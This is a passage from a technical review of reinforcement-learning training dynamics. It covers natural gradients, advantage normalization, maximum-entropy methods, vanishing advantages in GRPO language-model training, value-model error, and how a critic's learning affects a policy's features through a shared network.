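In these methods, a policy that has become certain still responds to the critic. If the critic's slope at the policy's action is corrected, the policy moves by a corresponding amount, because no factor like p(1−p) shrinks the update. The danger is that the slope may be wrong. Na and Lee note that the usual training makes the critic's values accurate without directly constraining their slopes, and in their one-state task the trained critic's slopes were irregular. That error is systematic, so averaging over more updates with the same critic won't remove it.

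### Natural gradients

The ordinary gradient measures the size of a step by how far the parameters move, regardless of how much the policy's behavior changes. The natural gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities.

For a Gaussian policy's mean, the Fisher information is 1/σ². The natural gradient is therefore about σ² Q′(μ), and it fades where the ordinary gradient did not. For the two-action softmax policy the effect is the opposite. The Fisher information of the logit difference z is p(1−p), and dividing by it gives

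p(1−p)Δ / p(1−p) = Δ

The logit difference now grows at a constant rate, so 1−p shrinks exponentially instead of like 1/t. Getting from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99 takes 4.6 units of αΔt instead of 108. If the policy starts out favoring the wrong action, getting from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5 also takes 4.6 units.

In a one-state problem with a separate logit for every action, an exact natural gradient step adds each action's reward, times the step size, to its logit. Adding advantages instead gives the same policy, because subtracting V(s) shifts every logit equally. In a near-deterministic policy, the favored action's advantage is close to zero, so almost all the change in the logits comes from lowering those of the rare actions, and the size of these updates doesn't shrink as the actions become rarer. The updates contain no noise because the values are exact.

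When actions are sampled, the agent observes a reward only for the action it took, so it has to divide that reward by the action's probability to keep the estimate correct on average. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* proves that this method can converge to any action, including the worst, with positive probability, even when the rewards have no noise.

A two-action example shows how. The rewards are 1 and 0.8, the policy starts out even, and the step size is 1. If the agent takes the worse action first, that action's logit rises by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and its probability rises to 83%. Taking it again raises the probability to 93%, and a third time to 97%. The better action becomes rare so quickly that, from the start, the agent has about a 36% chance of never trying it. With the ordinary gradient, the policy changes too slowly for this to happen.

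Subtracting a baseline helps. If the critic correctly predicts 0.9 for the even policy, the worse action's reward is below the prediction, so its logit goes down. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that with the state value as the baseline, the sampled natural gradient converges to the best policy at a rate of 1/t. The baseline makes the updates less aggressive, so the best action's probability never vanishes. Variance reduction, the usual explanation for baselines, can't account for this result because the variance stays unbounded. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) reports experiments on a three-action bandit in which the best action started with less than 1% of the probability. The choice of baseline changed the course of learning even when the variance was the same. With natural gradients, an inaccurate critic can therefore affect the final policy as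 well as the amount of noise during learning.

The natural gradient doesn't improve the signal-to-noise ratio per sample. In the two-action case it divides signal and noise by the same p(1−p), so the ratio is still √(p(1−p)) Δ/ν. At p = 0.99 with an accurate critic, one sample of the rare action moves the logit difference by 99Δ times the step size, and the noise in that return moves it by 100ν times the step size. Unless the returns are almost noiseless or the step size is tiny, a single lucky return could reverse a correct policy.

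These results are relevant to ordinary practice because researchers often interpret PPO as an approximate natural gradient method. However, PPO's clipping limits such jumps, and the proofs don't cover clipping.

### Advantage normalization

Many implementations of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to mean zero and standard deviation one. In the two-action case the advantages already average zero, and their variance is

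p(1−p)²Δ² + (1−p)p²Δ² = p(1−p)Δ²

Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation changes the expected gradient from p(1−p)Δ to √(p(1−p)). The gradient then falls by a factor of 5 instead of 25 between p = 0.5 and p = 0.99. It also no longer depends on the gap Δ, so a gap of 0.001 between two actions moves the policy as fast as a gap of 1.

The next table shows how many updates a policy starting at p = 0.5 needs to reach each level of certainty under each of the three rules, using exact values, a step size of 0.1 and a gap of 0.2.

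| Favored action's probability | Ordinary gradient | Normalized advantages | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 660 | 53 | 110 |
| 0.99 | 5,400 | 200 | 230 |
| 0.999 | 50,600 | 630 | 345 |

Normalization gets the policy to near-certainty much sooner. The normalized gradient still fades after that, but more slowly than the ordinary one, so 1−p falls like 1/t² instead of 1/t.

Return noise weakens the effect. The standard deviation of the estimated advantages includes the noise, so the normalized gradient is really

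p(1−p)Δ / √(p(1−p)Δ² + ν²)

As p approaches 1, the first term under the root vanishes, leaving only the second, so the expression behaves like p(1−p)Δ/ν and shrinks as fast as the ordinary gradient. With Δ = 0.2 and ν = 1, the noise dominates from the start and normalization has almost no effect. Normalization slows the shrinking only while the real differences between actions are large compared with the noise.

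In practice a batch mixes many states, and normalization uses one standard deviation for all of them, which can be useful. Suppose a batch has 1,000 steps. Ten come from a state where the policy is undecided and the advantages are ±0.1, and the rest come from states where the policy has settled and the advantages are close to zero. The standard deviation is 0.01, so normalization raises the ±0.1 advantages to ±10, and the policy gets a much larger update in the one state where it still has something to learn.

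If every advantage also contains an error with a standard deviation of 0.05, from the critic or from the returns, the batch's standard deviation is 0.051. After normalization, the undecided state's advantages are about ±2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.98. Early in training, when the policy was undecided everywhere, normalization would have scaled the same errors to 0.45. If the policy settles in the last undecided state too, the advantages are almost entirely error, and normalization scales that error up to a standard deviation of one. The score still shrinks the errors' effect on the logits of the settled states, but the amplified errors affect the logits in any state where the policy remains undecided, and they can change features that all the states share.

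The closest theoretical result concerns a different operation, dividing the whole gradient by its length. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* shows that this method converges exponentially fast with exact gradients but can settle on any action with sampled ones, as the natural gradient without a baseline can.

### A critic that never settles

So far the critic has been either accurate or wrong by some fixed amount. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn consider a critic that keeps changing its mind, and argue that it can feed the policy updates forever. (Mode collapse is the loss of variety in a policy's outputs.)

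One example is a language model that completes the phrase "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The critic's prediction starts at 0 and its step size is 1, so after each try its prediction equals the reward just received. The policy initially gives both words equal probability, and after each try it adds the advantage to the logit of the word it chose.

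| Try | Word | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" afterwards | Critic's prediction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | +1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | party | −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 3 | party | 0 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 4 | wedding | +0.5 | 0.88 | 1 |

Every switch from one word to the other widens the gap between the logits by 0.5, and repeating a word leaves the gap unchanged. Since the switches never stop, the gap grows without limit. Turner and Einhorn object that a modest difference in reward produces unlimited reinforcement for one word.

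One commenter replied that the advantage is fine, that the problem is the critic's step size, and that an oscillating value estimate doesn't cause mode collapse. Turner answered that it did in this example. The arithmetic supports the commenter. If "wedding" has probability p, a fraction 2p(1−p) of consecutive tries are switches, so the gap grows by an average of 2p(1−p) × 0.5 per try. With a perfect critic, "wedding" gains (1−p) × 0.5 each time the policy chooses it and "party" loses p × 0.5 each time the policy chooses it, so the average growth is the same. The averages match because the last reward is a noisy but unbiased estimate of V(s), apart from the small drift in the policy between tries. The oscillation therefore makes the updates arrive in occasional jumps of 0.5 instead of small, steady steps, without changing their average. It adds noise but no information, and the gradient still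 fades.

The objective causes the gap to grow without limit, since no finite gap is optimal when one word has a higher reward than the other. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues similarly that, in problems with many comparably good solutions, collapse is a structural consequence of maximizing expected return, and that poor exploration or weak regularization does not fully explain it.

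Turner's remedy is to subtract the critic's prediction for the action taken instead of its prediction for the state:

r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)

He calls this the action-conditioned TD error. In the example, "wedding" gains 1 and "party" gains 0.5 the first time each occurs. After that, both predictions are correct, so all updates are zero. The policy stops at 62% "wedding", the probability given by the softmax of the two rewards.

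This would remove the asymmetry between policy and critic, at least in a problem this simple. Each update to a word's logit is proportional to the change in the critic's prediction for that word, so the logit always equals its starting value plus the total change in the prediction divided by the critic's step size. The critic's predictions therefore determine the policy, which can't stop learning before the critic does. Another commenter asked whether the method was just reward prediction converted into probabilities, and was told that it is in the tabular case, from an even start.

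The drawback is that the policy no longer maximizes reward. One commenter described a warehouse robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for potentially injuring a coworker. If the robot starts from an even policy and ends at the softmax of those rewards, it still chooses the second outcome about once in 24,000 decisions. Other commenters pointed out that regularization already prevents collapse and has a better-understood optimum. An entropy bonus with a weight of 1 would hold the earlier policy at exactly the same 62%.

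Einhorn tested the method on a small transformer that played an iterated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The best strategy was to alternate between cooperating and defecting, which PPO learned immediately. With the method, the model alternated at first, then drifted toward a more random policy over thousands of epochs, though inconsistently between runs. Turner and Einhorn lean toward thinking that it was converging to equal probabilities for the two actions, and so losing what it had learned. The results also depended on details such as whether they normalized the advantages.

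### Maximum-entropy training

Maximum-entropy methods keep the policy from becoming near-deterministic. They add an entropy bonus, with weight τ, to the reward at every step, so the critic learns to predict the bonus too. The best policy is then the softmax of Q/τ. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is the best-known example.

With a large enough τ, the policy's updates go on carrying real information, but about a different objective from the original one.

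*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows how far the two objectives can diverge. In its toy problem, an action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. An agent that maximizes reward should therefore go to the good state.

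With τ = 1, a maximum-entropy agent should prefer the bad state. There it can act completely at random without further penalty, and a uniform choice over an interval of width 2 has entropy log 2, or 0.69, which makes the bad state worth about −0.3. In the good state it must keep its actions within an interval of width 0.2, whose entropy is log 0.2, or −1.61 (the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative), so the good state is worth about −0.6. SAC learned to choose the bad state, while PPO learned to choose the good one. The good state becomes worth more to a maximum-entropy agent once τ is a little below 0.9. More training at τ = 1 would not help, because SAC's policy was already optimal for its own objective.

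Zhang and colleagues also prove that any problem with continuous actions can be modified to produce this effect. Adding extra states can make the maximum-entropy policy in a chosen state follow any distribution while leaving the reward-maximizing policy unchanged. Because those problems are built to mislead, they also compared SAC and PPO on more realistic simulations. SAC did worse at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, all of which need precise actions at critical moments. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and making a one-legged robot hop. On the wall task, PPO got stuck, while SAC got past the wall because of its preference for entropy.

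In the vehicle task, they trained a second critic on the SAC agent's own data, without the entropy term. In one state where the vehicle was about to leave the path, this second critic gave its highest values to steering back, while the policy steered further away. The state came from the policy's own training data, and a vanishing gradient did not cause the disagreement. When they modified SAC to follow the second critic wherever the two critics differed strongly, the agent mostly corrected its behavior on both the vehicle and the quadrotor. They don't propose this as a practical algorithm, because it requires comparing the two critics across the whole range of actions in each state, which is unrealistic when actions have many dimensions.

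## Identical rewards within a group in language-model training

In most of the cases so far, the learning signal faded because the policy had settled on one action. Many language models are trained with an algorithm whose advantages can be exactly zero even while the policy still varies its actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The reward usually arrives only at the end, when a program checks whether the final answer is right.

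### How GRPO computes an advantage

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and it has no critic. For each prompt, training goes through these steps:

1. The model samples a group of G answers, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets the result as its advantage.
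4. The policy takes a clipped update like PPO's. Many versions add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

The group's mean reward replaces the critic's prediction. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) derives that if k of the G answers are right, the advantage is √((G−k)/k) for a right answer and −√(k/(G−k)) for a wrong one. If seven of eight answers are right, the advantages are 0.38 and −2.65. If all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

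Within a single group, the squared advantages add up to 8 whether one answer is wrong or four are, but the signal stops abruptly when none is wrong, because the sum is then 0.

The signal does fade when averaged over many groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the update from a group of G answers, k of them right, equals √(k(G−k))/G times the difference between the average score, ∇ log π, of the right answers and that of the wrong ones. In a very large group this factor becomes √(p(1−p)), where p is the chance that an answer is right, which is the same factor that normalized advantages gave in the two-action case. The signal fades faster in small groups. With G = 8 the factor averages 0.21 at p = 0.9 and 0.026 at p = 0.99, compared with 0.30 and 0.10 in a very large group. By the paper's rule, getting within 10% of the large-group value takes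 about 14 answers per prompt at p = 0.9 and 126 at p = 0.99.

The chance that all rewards in a group match is p^G + (1−p)^G:

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The formula is symmetric, so a success rate of 1% produces groups with identical rewards as often as a success rate of 99%. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model of about a billion parameters solved only 0.08% of grade-school math problems with one prompt format. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight answers are entirely wrong. Another format raised the success rate to 18.3%, and 80% of groups then had mixed results.

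An average success rate can hide how many groups have identical rewards. If a model always solves half of its prompts and never solves the other half, its average is 50%, but no group has mixed rewards.

### Identical rewards without identical answers

A near-deterministic policy writes nearly the same answer every time, so its rewards match. But rewards can also match when the policy is far from deterministic. A model might solve an equation sometimes by factoring and sometimes with the quadratic formula, and be right every time. Its advantages are then all zero even though its entropy is high. Eight different wrong answers also earn equal rewards.

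A softmax policy's gradient shrinks as the policy concentrates on one action. In GRPO, the advantages can vanish even when the policy samples varied answers, because those answers can all receive the same reward. More randomness helps only if it produces a mix of right and wrong answers within the group.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, treats falling entropy and identical rewards as separate problems. In its early GRPO runs, entropy fell quickly and some groups contained nearly identical answers, so the recipe raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. The old limit removed the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to above 0.012 in one round of updates, but it did not effectively limit a token at 0.9. To address identical rewards, the recipe changes which prompts enter the batch.

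Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Too Correct to Learn*, blur this distinction. They study saturated data, meaning problems that the model already mostly solves, and suggest that contrast between differently written solutions can restore the gradient even when all the solutions are right. Their own derivation doesn't support this. Their method samples half of each group normally. For the other half, it picks at random among the most probable tokens, with equal chances. The variance of the combined group's rewards is

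½(σ₁² + σ₂²) + ¼(μ₁ − μ₂)²

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the rewards in each half. If every answer is right, both terms are zero however different the texts are. The method works because the more random half sometimes makes mistakes. One error among eight answers is enough to give the group a signal.

Agreement between final answers doesn't reliably show whether rewards within a group differ either. *COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mostly compares rewards within a group when its final answers differ, and between prompts when they agree. If a group consists of six different wrong answers, disagreement is at its maximum, so the method gives most of the weight to the within-group comparison, which is zero because all six rewards are the same.

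### How often it happens

In *VL-Rethinker*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) named the problem "Vanishing Advantages". They trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that reads images and text, with eight answers per question. The share of examples with a nonzero advantage fell from about 40% to below 20% within 256 gradient steps. So about 60% of examples gave no signal at the start, before reinforcement learning had changed the policy, because the questions were poorly matched to the model.

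*EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with groups of eight. The share of steps with identical rewards within a group also started high and rose modestly, from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training. *DAPO*, with 16 answers per prompt, reports that the share of prompts with only right answers kept increasing.

In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the share of groups with identical rewards as a diagnostic, which they call the Advantage Collapse Rate. Across Qwen2.5 models trained on 500 problems of intermediate difficulty, it ranged from 28% for the largest model (14 billion parameters) to 45% for the smallest (0.5 billion). For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, all answers were wrong in 24.8% of groups and all were right in 15.2%. Most of the lost signal for that model therefore came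 from groups where every answer failed and the policy still had a lot to gain.

The rate in the first 100 steps accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy across 245 training setups, which makes it a useful early warning. But the setups differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, each of which can affect accuracy directly, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the poor performance the missing gradients caused.

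A policy can still change after a group gives no signal, because updates from other prompts change its parameters and the same prompt may produce mixed rewards the next time. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 156 prompts over five runs with groups of eight and found that every prompt received updates in at least one run. The prompts it classed as unlearnable contributed to an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. But 35 of the 156 got at least as many updates as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly, so missing gradients can't fully explain the slow improvement.

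A policy can still change when all advantages are zero if the objective includes a KL penalty, because the penalty still has a gradient. Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. The reward gave no signal, but the model's answers soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short answers incur a smaller penalty. On eight easier problems, progress stopped once accuracy reached 100%, and the penalty again dominated. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that the penalty also dominated on 190 problems that a model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts.

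### What the remedies gain

*DAPO*'s remedy, dynamic sampling, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full. Adding it raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. Dynamic sampling was the last of several changes, so the eight-point gain is its effect on top of the others.

Dynamic sampling requires generating extra text. He and colleagues found that it used 1.8 times the resources of GRPO and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH problems from 65.0 to 68.3. Discarding groups with identical rewards without replacing them required no extra resources and reached 67.1. Since these groups have no gradient in their setup, dropping them can only change how much weight the other groups get. *DAPO* addresses the concern about extra generation by arguing that the longest answers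 usually determine generation time anyway, and reports that its run reached the same performance sooner.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling focuses training too heavily on problems of medium difficulty, and instead generates more answers for hard prompts. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts each prompt's difficulty first, to avoid generating answers that training would discard.

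Wang and colleagues store answers with nonzero advantages and replay them, favoring those with the largest advantages. Other methods change the baseline so that a group with identical rewards still provides a signal. He and colleagues include invented rewards when computing the group's mean and standard deviation, so that answers come out above average when all are right and below average when all are wrong. In *BV-Blend*, Chang, Wu and Chang (2026) mix average rewards from earlier prompts on similar subjects into the baseline. That average is a crude critic, since it predicts a reward from past experience.

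| Remedy | Model | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling (*DAPO*) | Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | 42 | 50 |
| Replay (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVision | 26.0 | 29.8 |
| Invented rewards (He and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 65.0 | 74.1 |
| Past averages (Chang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of six math tests | 45.5 | 51.7 |
| More random sampling (Liang and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 26.6 | 41.7 |

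These gains aren't directly comparable, and some of the baselines are weak. On the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, He and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.3 before any reinforcement learning, 65.3 after GRPO and 69.7 after their modified version, which therefore recovered only 4.4 of the 21 points lost. The 15.1-point gain in the last row is the largest that Liang and colleagues report in single-attempt accuracy. Their smaller model gained 5.3 points on the same test, and the larger one gained about 1 point on two tests outside mathematics.

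*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) independently tested two other remedies, which create a signal from the model's own uncertainty or confidence. On small Qwen3.5 models, both performed close to the GRPO baseline.

Changing the baseline can't improve the policy on average if the model always solves the problem. Even if every right answer gets an advantage of 0.5, the average update is zero, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own choices. Each individual update only reinforces the answers the model happened to sample. If the model is right 95% of the time, a group of all right answers does provide some information, because reinforcing them makes right answers slightly more probable on average.

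### PPO with a value model

In GRPO, a group whose responses all receive the same reward gives the policy no training signal. But GRPO has no critic, so it can't be used to study how a critic keeps learning while the policy stalls. That requires an algorithm with a critic, such as PPO.

In language-model PPO, the critic (usually called a value model) predicts the final reward from the prompt and the answer so far. It can be a second full-sized network, as in *T1* (2026), which trains a policy and a critic of 122 billion parameters each. It can also be a small output attached to the policy's network, as in *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026), which trains models to decide when to use tools such as a search engine.

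PPO usually computes advantages with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the advantage of each token is the final reward minus the critic's prediction before that token. At lower values of λ, the advantage depends more on the critic's later predictions.

Suppose a model always solves a certain problem and gets a reward of 1, but its critic predicts 0.7 throughout. GRPO would give zero advantages. PPO with λ = 1 gives every token an advantage of 0.3, but the resulting policy updates are only noise that averages to zero, for the same reason as with the invented rewards. The critic has an error of 0.3 on every sample, so each update to it consistently pushes its prediction toward 1.

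This is the asymmetry the hypothesis requires, though the policy here doesn't have to be near-deterministic. The asymmetry lasts only until the critic predicts 1, because the critic then has nothing left to learn about this problem.

Fatemi and colleagues argue that PPO still gives the policy a useful signal where GRPO's signal collapses. Their analysis uses λ = 0.95, a common setting, and no discounting. Suppose the only surprise comes at the last token, where the reward is 0.3 higher than predicted. The advantage then shrinks by 5% with each token further back, so choices that end a correct answer sooner get more reinforcement. The average advantage over an answer of T tokens is about 20 × 0.3/T, or 0.006 for 1,000 tokens and 0.003 for 2,000. By the same reasoning, longer answers are preferable when every answer is wrong and earns a negative reward.

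In the experiments, PPO did keep changing the policy. After training on eight problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer on MATH-500 fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, and its accuracy from 84.2% to 81.0%.

But the pressure toward short answers depends on the critic being wrong. If the critic predicts 1 for a problem that the model always solves, the prediction error at the last token is zero, and PPO's advantages vanish just as GRPO's do. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the critic stays short of the true return because a penalty ties it to its earlier values. But if the penalty ties each version of the critic to the one before, it slows the critic without stopping it. A critic that closes half the remaining gap at each update would move from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and on toward 1, and the training signals for the policy and the critic would vanish together.

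### Value-model error during training

The usual measure of a value model is explained variance:

1 − Var(return − prediction) / Var(return)

It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant. A negative value means subtracting the critic's prediction adds noise to the advantages.

A rise in explained variance doesn't necessarily mean that the critic has improved. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, show that it equals

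(S − E) / (S + N)

where S is how much the true value varies between states, E is the variance of the critic's error, and N is the randomness in the outcome that remains once the state is known. With S = 0.10, E = 0.02 and N = 0.10, explained variance is 0.40. If the policy becomes more predictable and N falls to 0.05, explained variance rises to 0.53 with no change in the critic's error. And if every answer in a batch is right, the returns have no variance and the measure is undefined.

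Pan and colleagues tracked the critic's explained variance while training small language models on four tasks. With PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps. The policy's gradients were unusually large then, because a poor critic made the advantages noisy. Their method uses the critic only when its explained variance is positive, and otherwise uses the average return. On Sokoban, a shopping task and mathematics, it used the critic more as training went on.

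The fourth task, a grid game called FrozenLake, gave the opposite result. The policy stopped improving around step 80, and the critic became less reliable at the same time, whereas the hypothesis predicts that the critic keeps improving after the policy stalls. One run on one game isn't conclusive, but it shows that a stalled policy doesn't guarantee a stable problem for the critic to finish learning.

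Pan and colleagues don't report a policy gradient close to zero alongside a critic whose error is still falling.

Measuring the critic's error directly avoids the problem with explained variance. *TPPO* (2026) compared critics' predictions with success rates estimated by sampling, at several points within answers to AIME problems. A critic trained to track how the value changes over an answer had a smaller error at every point than a standard PPO critic. Better training could therefore have reduced the standard critic's error.

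*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) identifies one source of such errors in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their critics missed changes in value within an answer, such as the drop in the chance of success after a mistake. The paper attributes this partly to training on every token, since neighboring tokens produce nearly the same update. Training the critic at a few well-separated points reduced the error and also improved the policy. In those runs, standard training was not correcting the critic's errors, and the policy could still benefit from a better critic for at least part of training.

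## What the critic goes on learning, and whether the policy's features move with it

The critic's update does not contain the factor p(1−p) that shrinks the policy's update near certainty. If the targets are full observed returns, the critic's average update in state s is

β · (V(s) − V̂(s)) · ∇V̂(s)

where V̂(s) is the critic's prediction and V(s) is the true value under the current policy. The size of the update depends on how wrong the prediction is. If the critic is equally wrong about a random policy and a nearly deterministic one, its error is an equally strong training signal in both cases.

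A settled policy even makes the critic easier to train. The policy's random choices add noise to the returns, and that noise disappears as the choices become certain. The true values also stop shifting once the policy stops changing. If the game itself has no randomness, one episode then gives an exact target for every state it visits. So as p approaches 1, the critic's signal-to-noise ratio rises while the policy's falls.

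### Two levels with the same right move

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a goal, with a discount factor of 0.999. It plays two levels equally often, and they open with the same scene against different backgrounds. The correct move in both openings is to go right. The agent needs 50 steps to finish one level and 200 to finish the other, so the opening states are worth 9.51 and 8.19.

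A critic that ignores the background does best by predicting the mean, 8.85, which is wrong by 0.66 in each level. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) proves that, in general, a critic that minimizes squared error without observing which environment it is in targets the average value across environments. In a small example from the paper, this pushed the advantages above zero in the easy environment and below zero in the hard one.

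The policy has much less to gain than the critic from further learning. A wrong move adds two steps, one to make it and one to undo it, which lowers the return by about 0.02. If the policy already goes right 99% of the time, its expected gradient in the opening state is about 0.0002, and at 99.9% it is about 0.00002. The critic's error is 0.66 in both cases, and the critic can remove it only by learning a feature that distinguishes the levels, such as the background.

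The policy doesn't need that feature to act well, but it benefits if the critic has it, because an error of ±0.66 in the baseline adds noise to the policy's updates. With full returns and p = 0.99, the policy would need about half a million visits to the opening state before the signal in its gradient was twice that noise. PPO's usual setting of λ = 0.95 removes most of the noise, because the critic is wrong by nearly the same amount at the next step and the two errors almost cancel. About 0.013 of the error remains while the levels look alike, still close to the 0.02 at stake.

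In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) describe two levels of Ninja, a platform game in Procgen, whose opening views differ only in decoration. A PPO agent finished one in 24 steps and the other in 50, earning a reward of 10 each time. At a discount factor of 0.999, the opening views are therefore worth 9.76 and 9.51. After training on 200 levels, the agent's critic gave the shorter level the higher value, although the layout visible at the start doesn't show how long a level is. Raileanu and Fergus conclude that the critic had memorized the lengths and recognized levels by details such as a black or blue background. They argue that predicting value accurately takes more information than choosing the best action.

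### Where the critic's learning stops

Once the policy has settled, the critic can run out of errors to correct if the levels are fixed and contain no randomness. A critic that stored one number per level and corrected a tenth of its error on each visit would reduce an error of 0.66 to less than 0.01 in 40 visits. A neural network takes longer because it first has to learn features that separate the levels. How long the critic keeps learning after the policy settles therefore depends on how hard those features are to learn.

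The critic's predictions still change in states that the settled policy no longer visits, because they share parameters with its predictions for the states the policy does visit, but nothing corrects them. Late learning can therefore make the critic more accurate in familiar states but no better, or even worse, in the unfamiliar ones where a disagreement between policy and critic would show up.

Lower value error may also reflect memorization. Raileanu and Fergus trained six PPO agents with shared trunks on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels scored higher on new levels but had larger value errors at the end of training. This correlation is weak evidence that accurate values harm the policy, because adding levels would by itself make memorization harder and improve generalization. The agents' value predictions on one Ninja level are more informative. The 200-level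 agent's predictions rose almost linearly as it approached the goal, as if they tracked the number of steps remaining, while the 10,000-level agent's predictions did not.

This affects the last step of the hypothesis, in which the critic responds to features it learned late. If those features are the backgrounds of particular training levels, they carry no information about value in a new level. The critic could then disagree with the policy there without being a better guide to reward than the policy is.

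### How much training each part can use

The critic often has more left to learn than the policy. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) introduced PPG, an algorithm that trains the policy and critic on separate schedules. In its policy phase, PPG trains the two as separate networks with PPO's usual objectives. After 32 rounds, an auxiliary phase reuses all the stored data to train the critic further and pass value information to the policy's network.

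This let Cobbe and colleagues vary the number of passes over the data for each part separately. For the policy, a single pass was almost always best or close to best. Ordinary PPO, which has to use the same number for the policy and the critic, did best with three. They infer that the extra passes help PPO mainly by training its critic. In the auxiliary phase, more passes generally improved the score, but the gains tapered off at around six.

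So the critic could still learn from data that was of little further use to the policy. But these results are scores over whole Procgen training runs, so they don't show how the critic's error changed after the policy became near-deterministic. The critic's greater tolerance for reused data may also have nothing to do with shrinking advantages.

### Small gradients and large steps

If the policy and critic are separate networks, ordinary gradient descent would barely move the features of a policy that was near-deterministic everywhere.

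Most implementations of PPO use Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by a running average of its recent gradient size. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that this makes the steps insensitive to the scale of the gradient. If every gradient shrinks 25-fold and stays there, Adam's steps return to nearly their old size once its averages have adjusted, but their direction then depends mostly on noise.

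A rough calculation shows that noise alone can move a policy's parameters far enough to matter. Garcin and colleagues trained their separate policy networks on Procgen with a learning rate of 0.0005, and each policy received about 12,000 updates. If the second half of those updates contained only independent noise, each parameter would drift by about 0.0005 × √6,000, or 0.04, which is comparable to the starting weights in a layer with several hundred inputs. Adam stops compensating for small gradients only when they fall well below a small constant in its formula, which was 0.00001 in these runs.

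Even when the policy has its own network, a small gradient therefore doesn't stop its features from changing unless the update steps are also small.

The policy can drift in this way without losing much reward. If noise lowers the probability of the right action in a familiar state from 99% to 90%, the expected gradient rises ninefold and pushes the policy back. States that the agent never visits get no such correction, so its behavior there could change while its behavior in training stayed the same.

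### What a shared trunk adds

With a shared trunk, the critic's error moves the policy's features directly. To a first approximation, one critic update in state s changes a policy logit in another state s̄ by

Δz(s̄) ≈ β · δ · [∇z(s̄) · ∇V̂(s)]

where the gradients run over the shared parameters and the dot between them is a dot product. The formula contains no action probability and no advantage. In the two-level example at p = 0.99, δ is about 0.66 with full returns, while the advantage of going right is about 0.0002. Loss weights and advantage normalization change the balance, but the critic can easily have the larger influence on the trunk.

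In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) use a similar approximation to study churn, changes in a network's outputs for inputs outside the current training batch. They point out that PPO's clipping applies only to the states in the batch, so an update can push the policy outside the permitted range in other states. They found clear policy churn in PPO on simulated robots. Penalizing churn raised the final return of a large network on a four-legged walking task from about 3,000 to 4,900.

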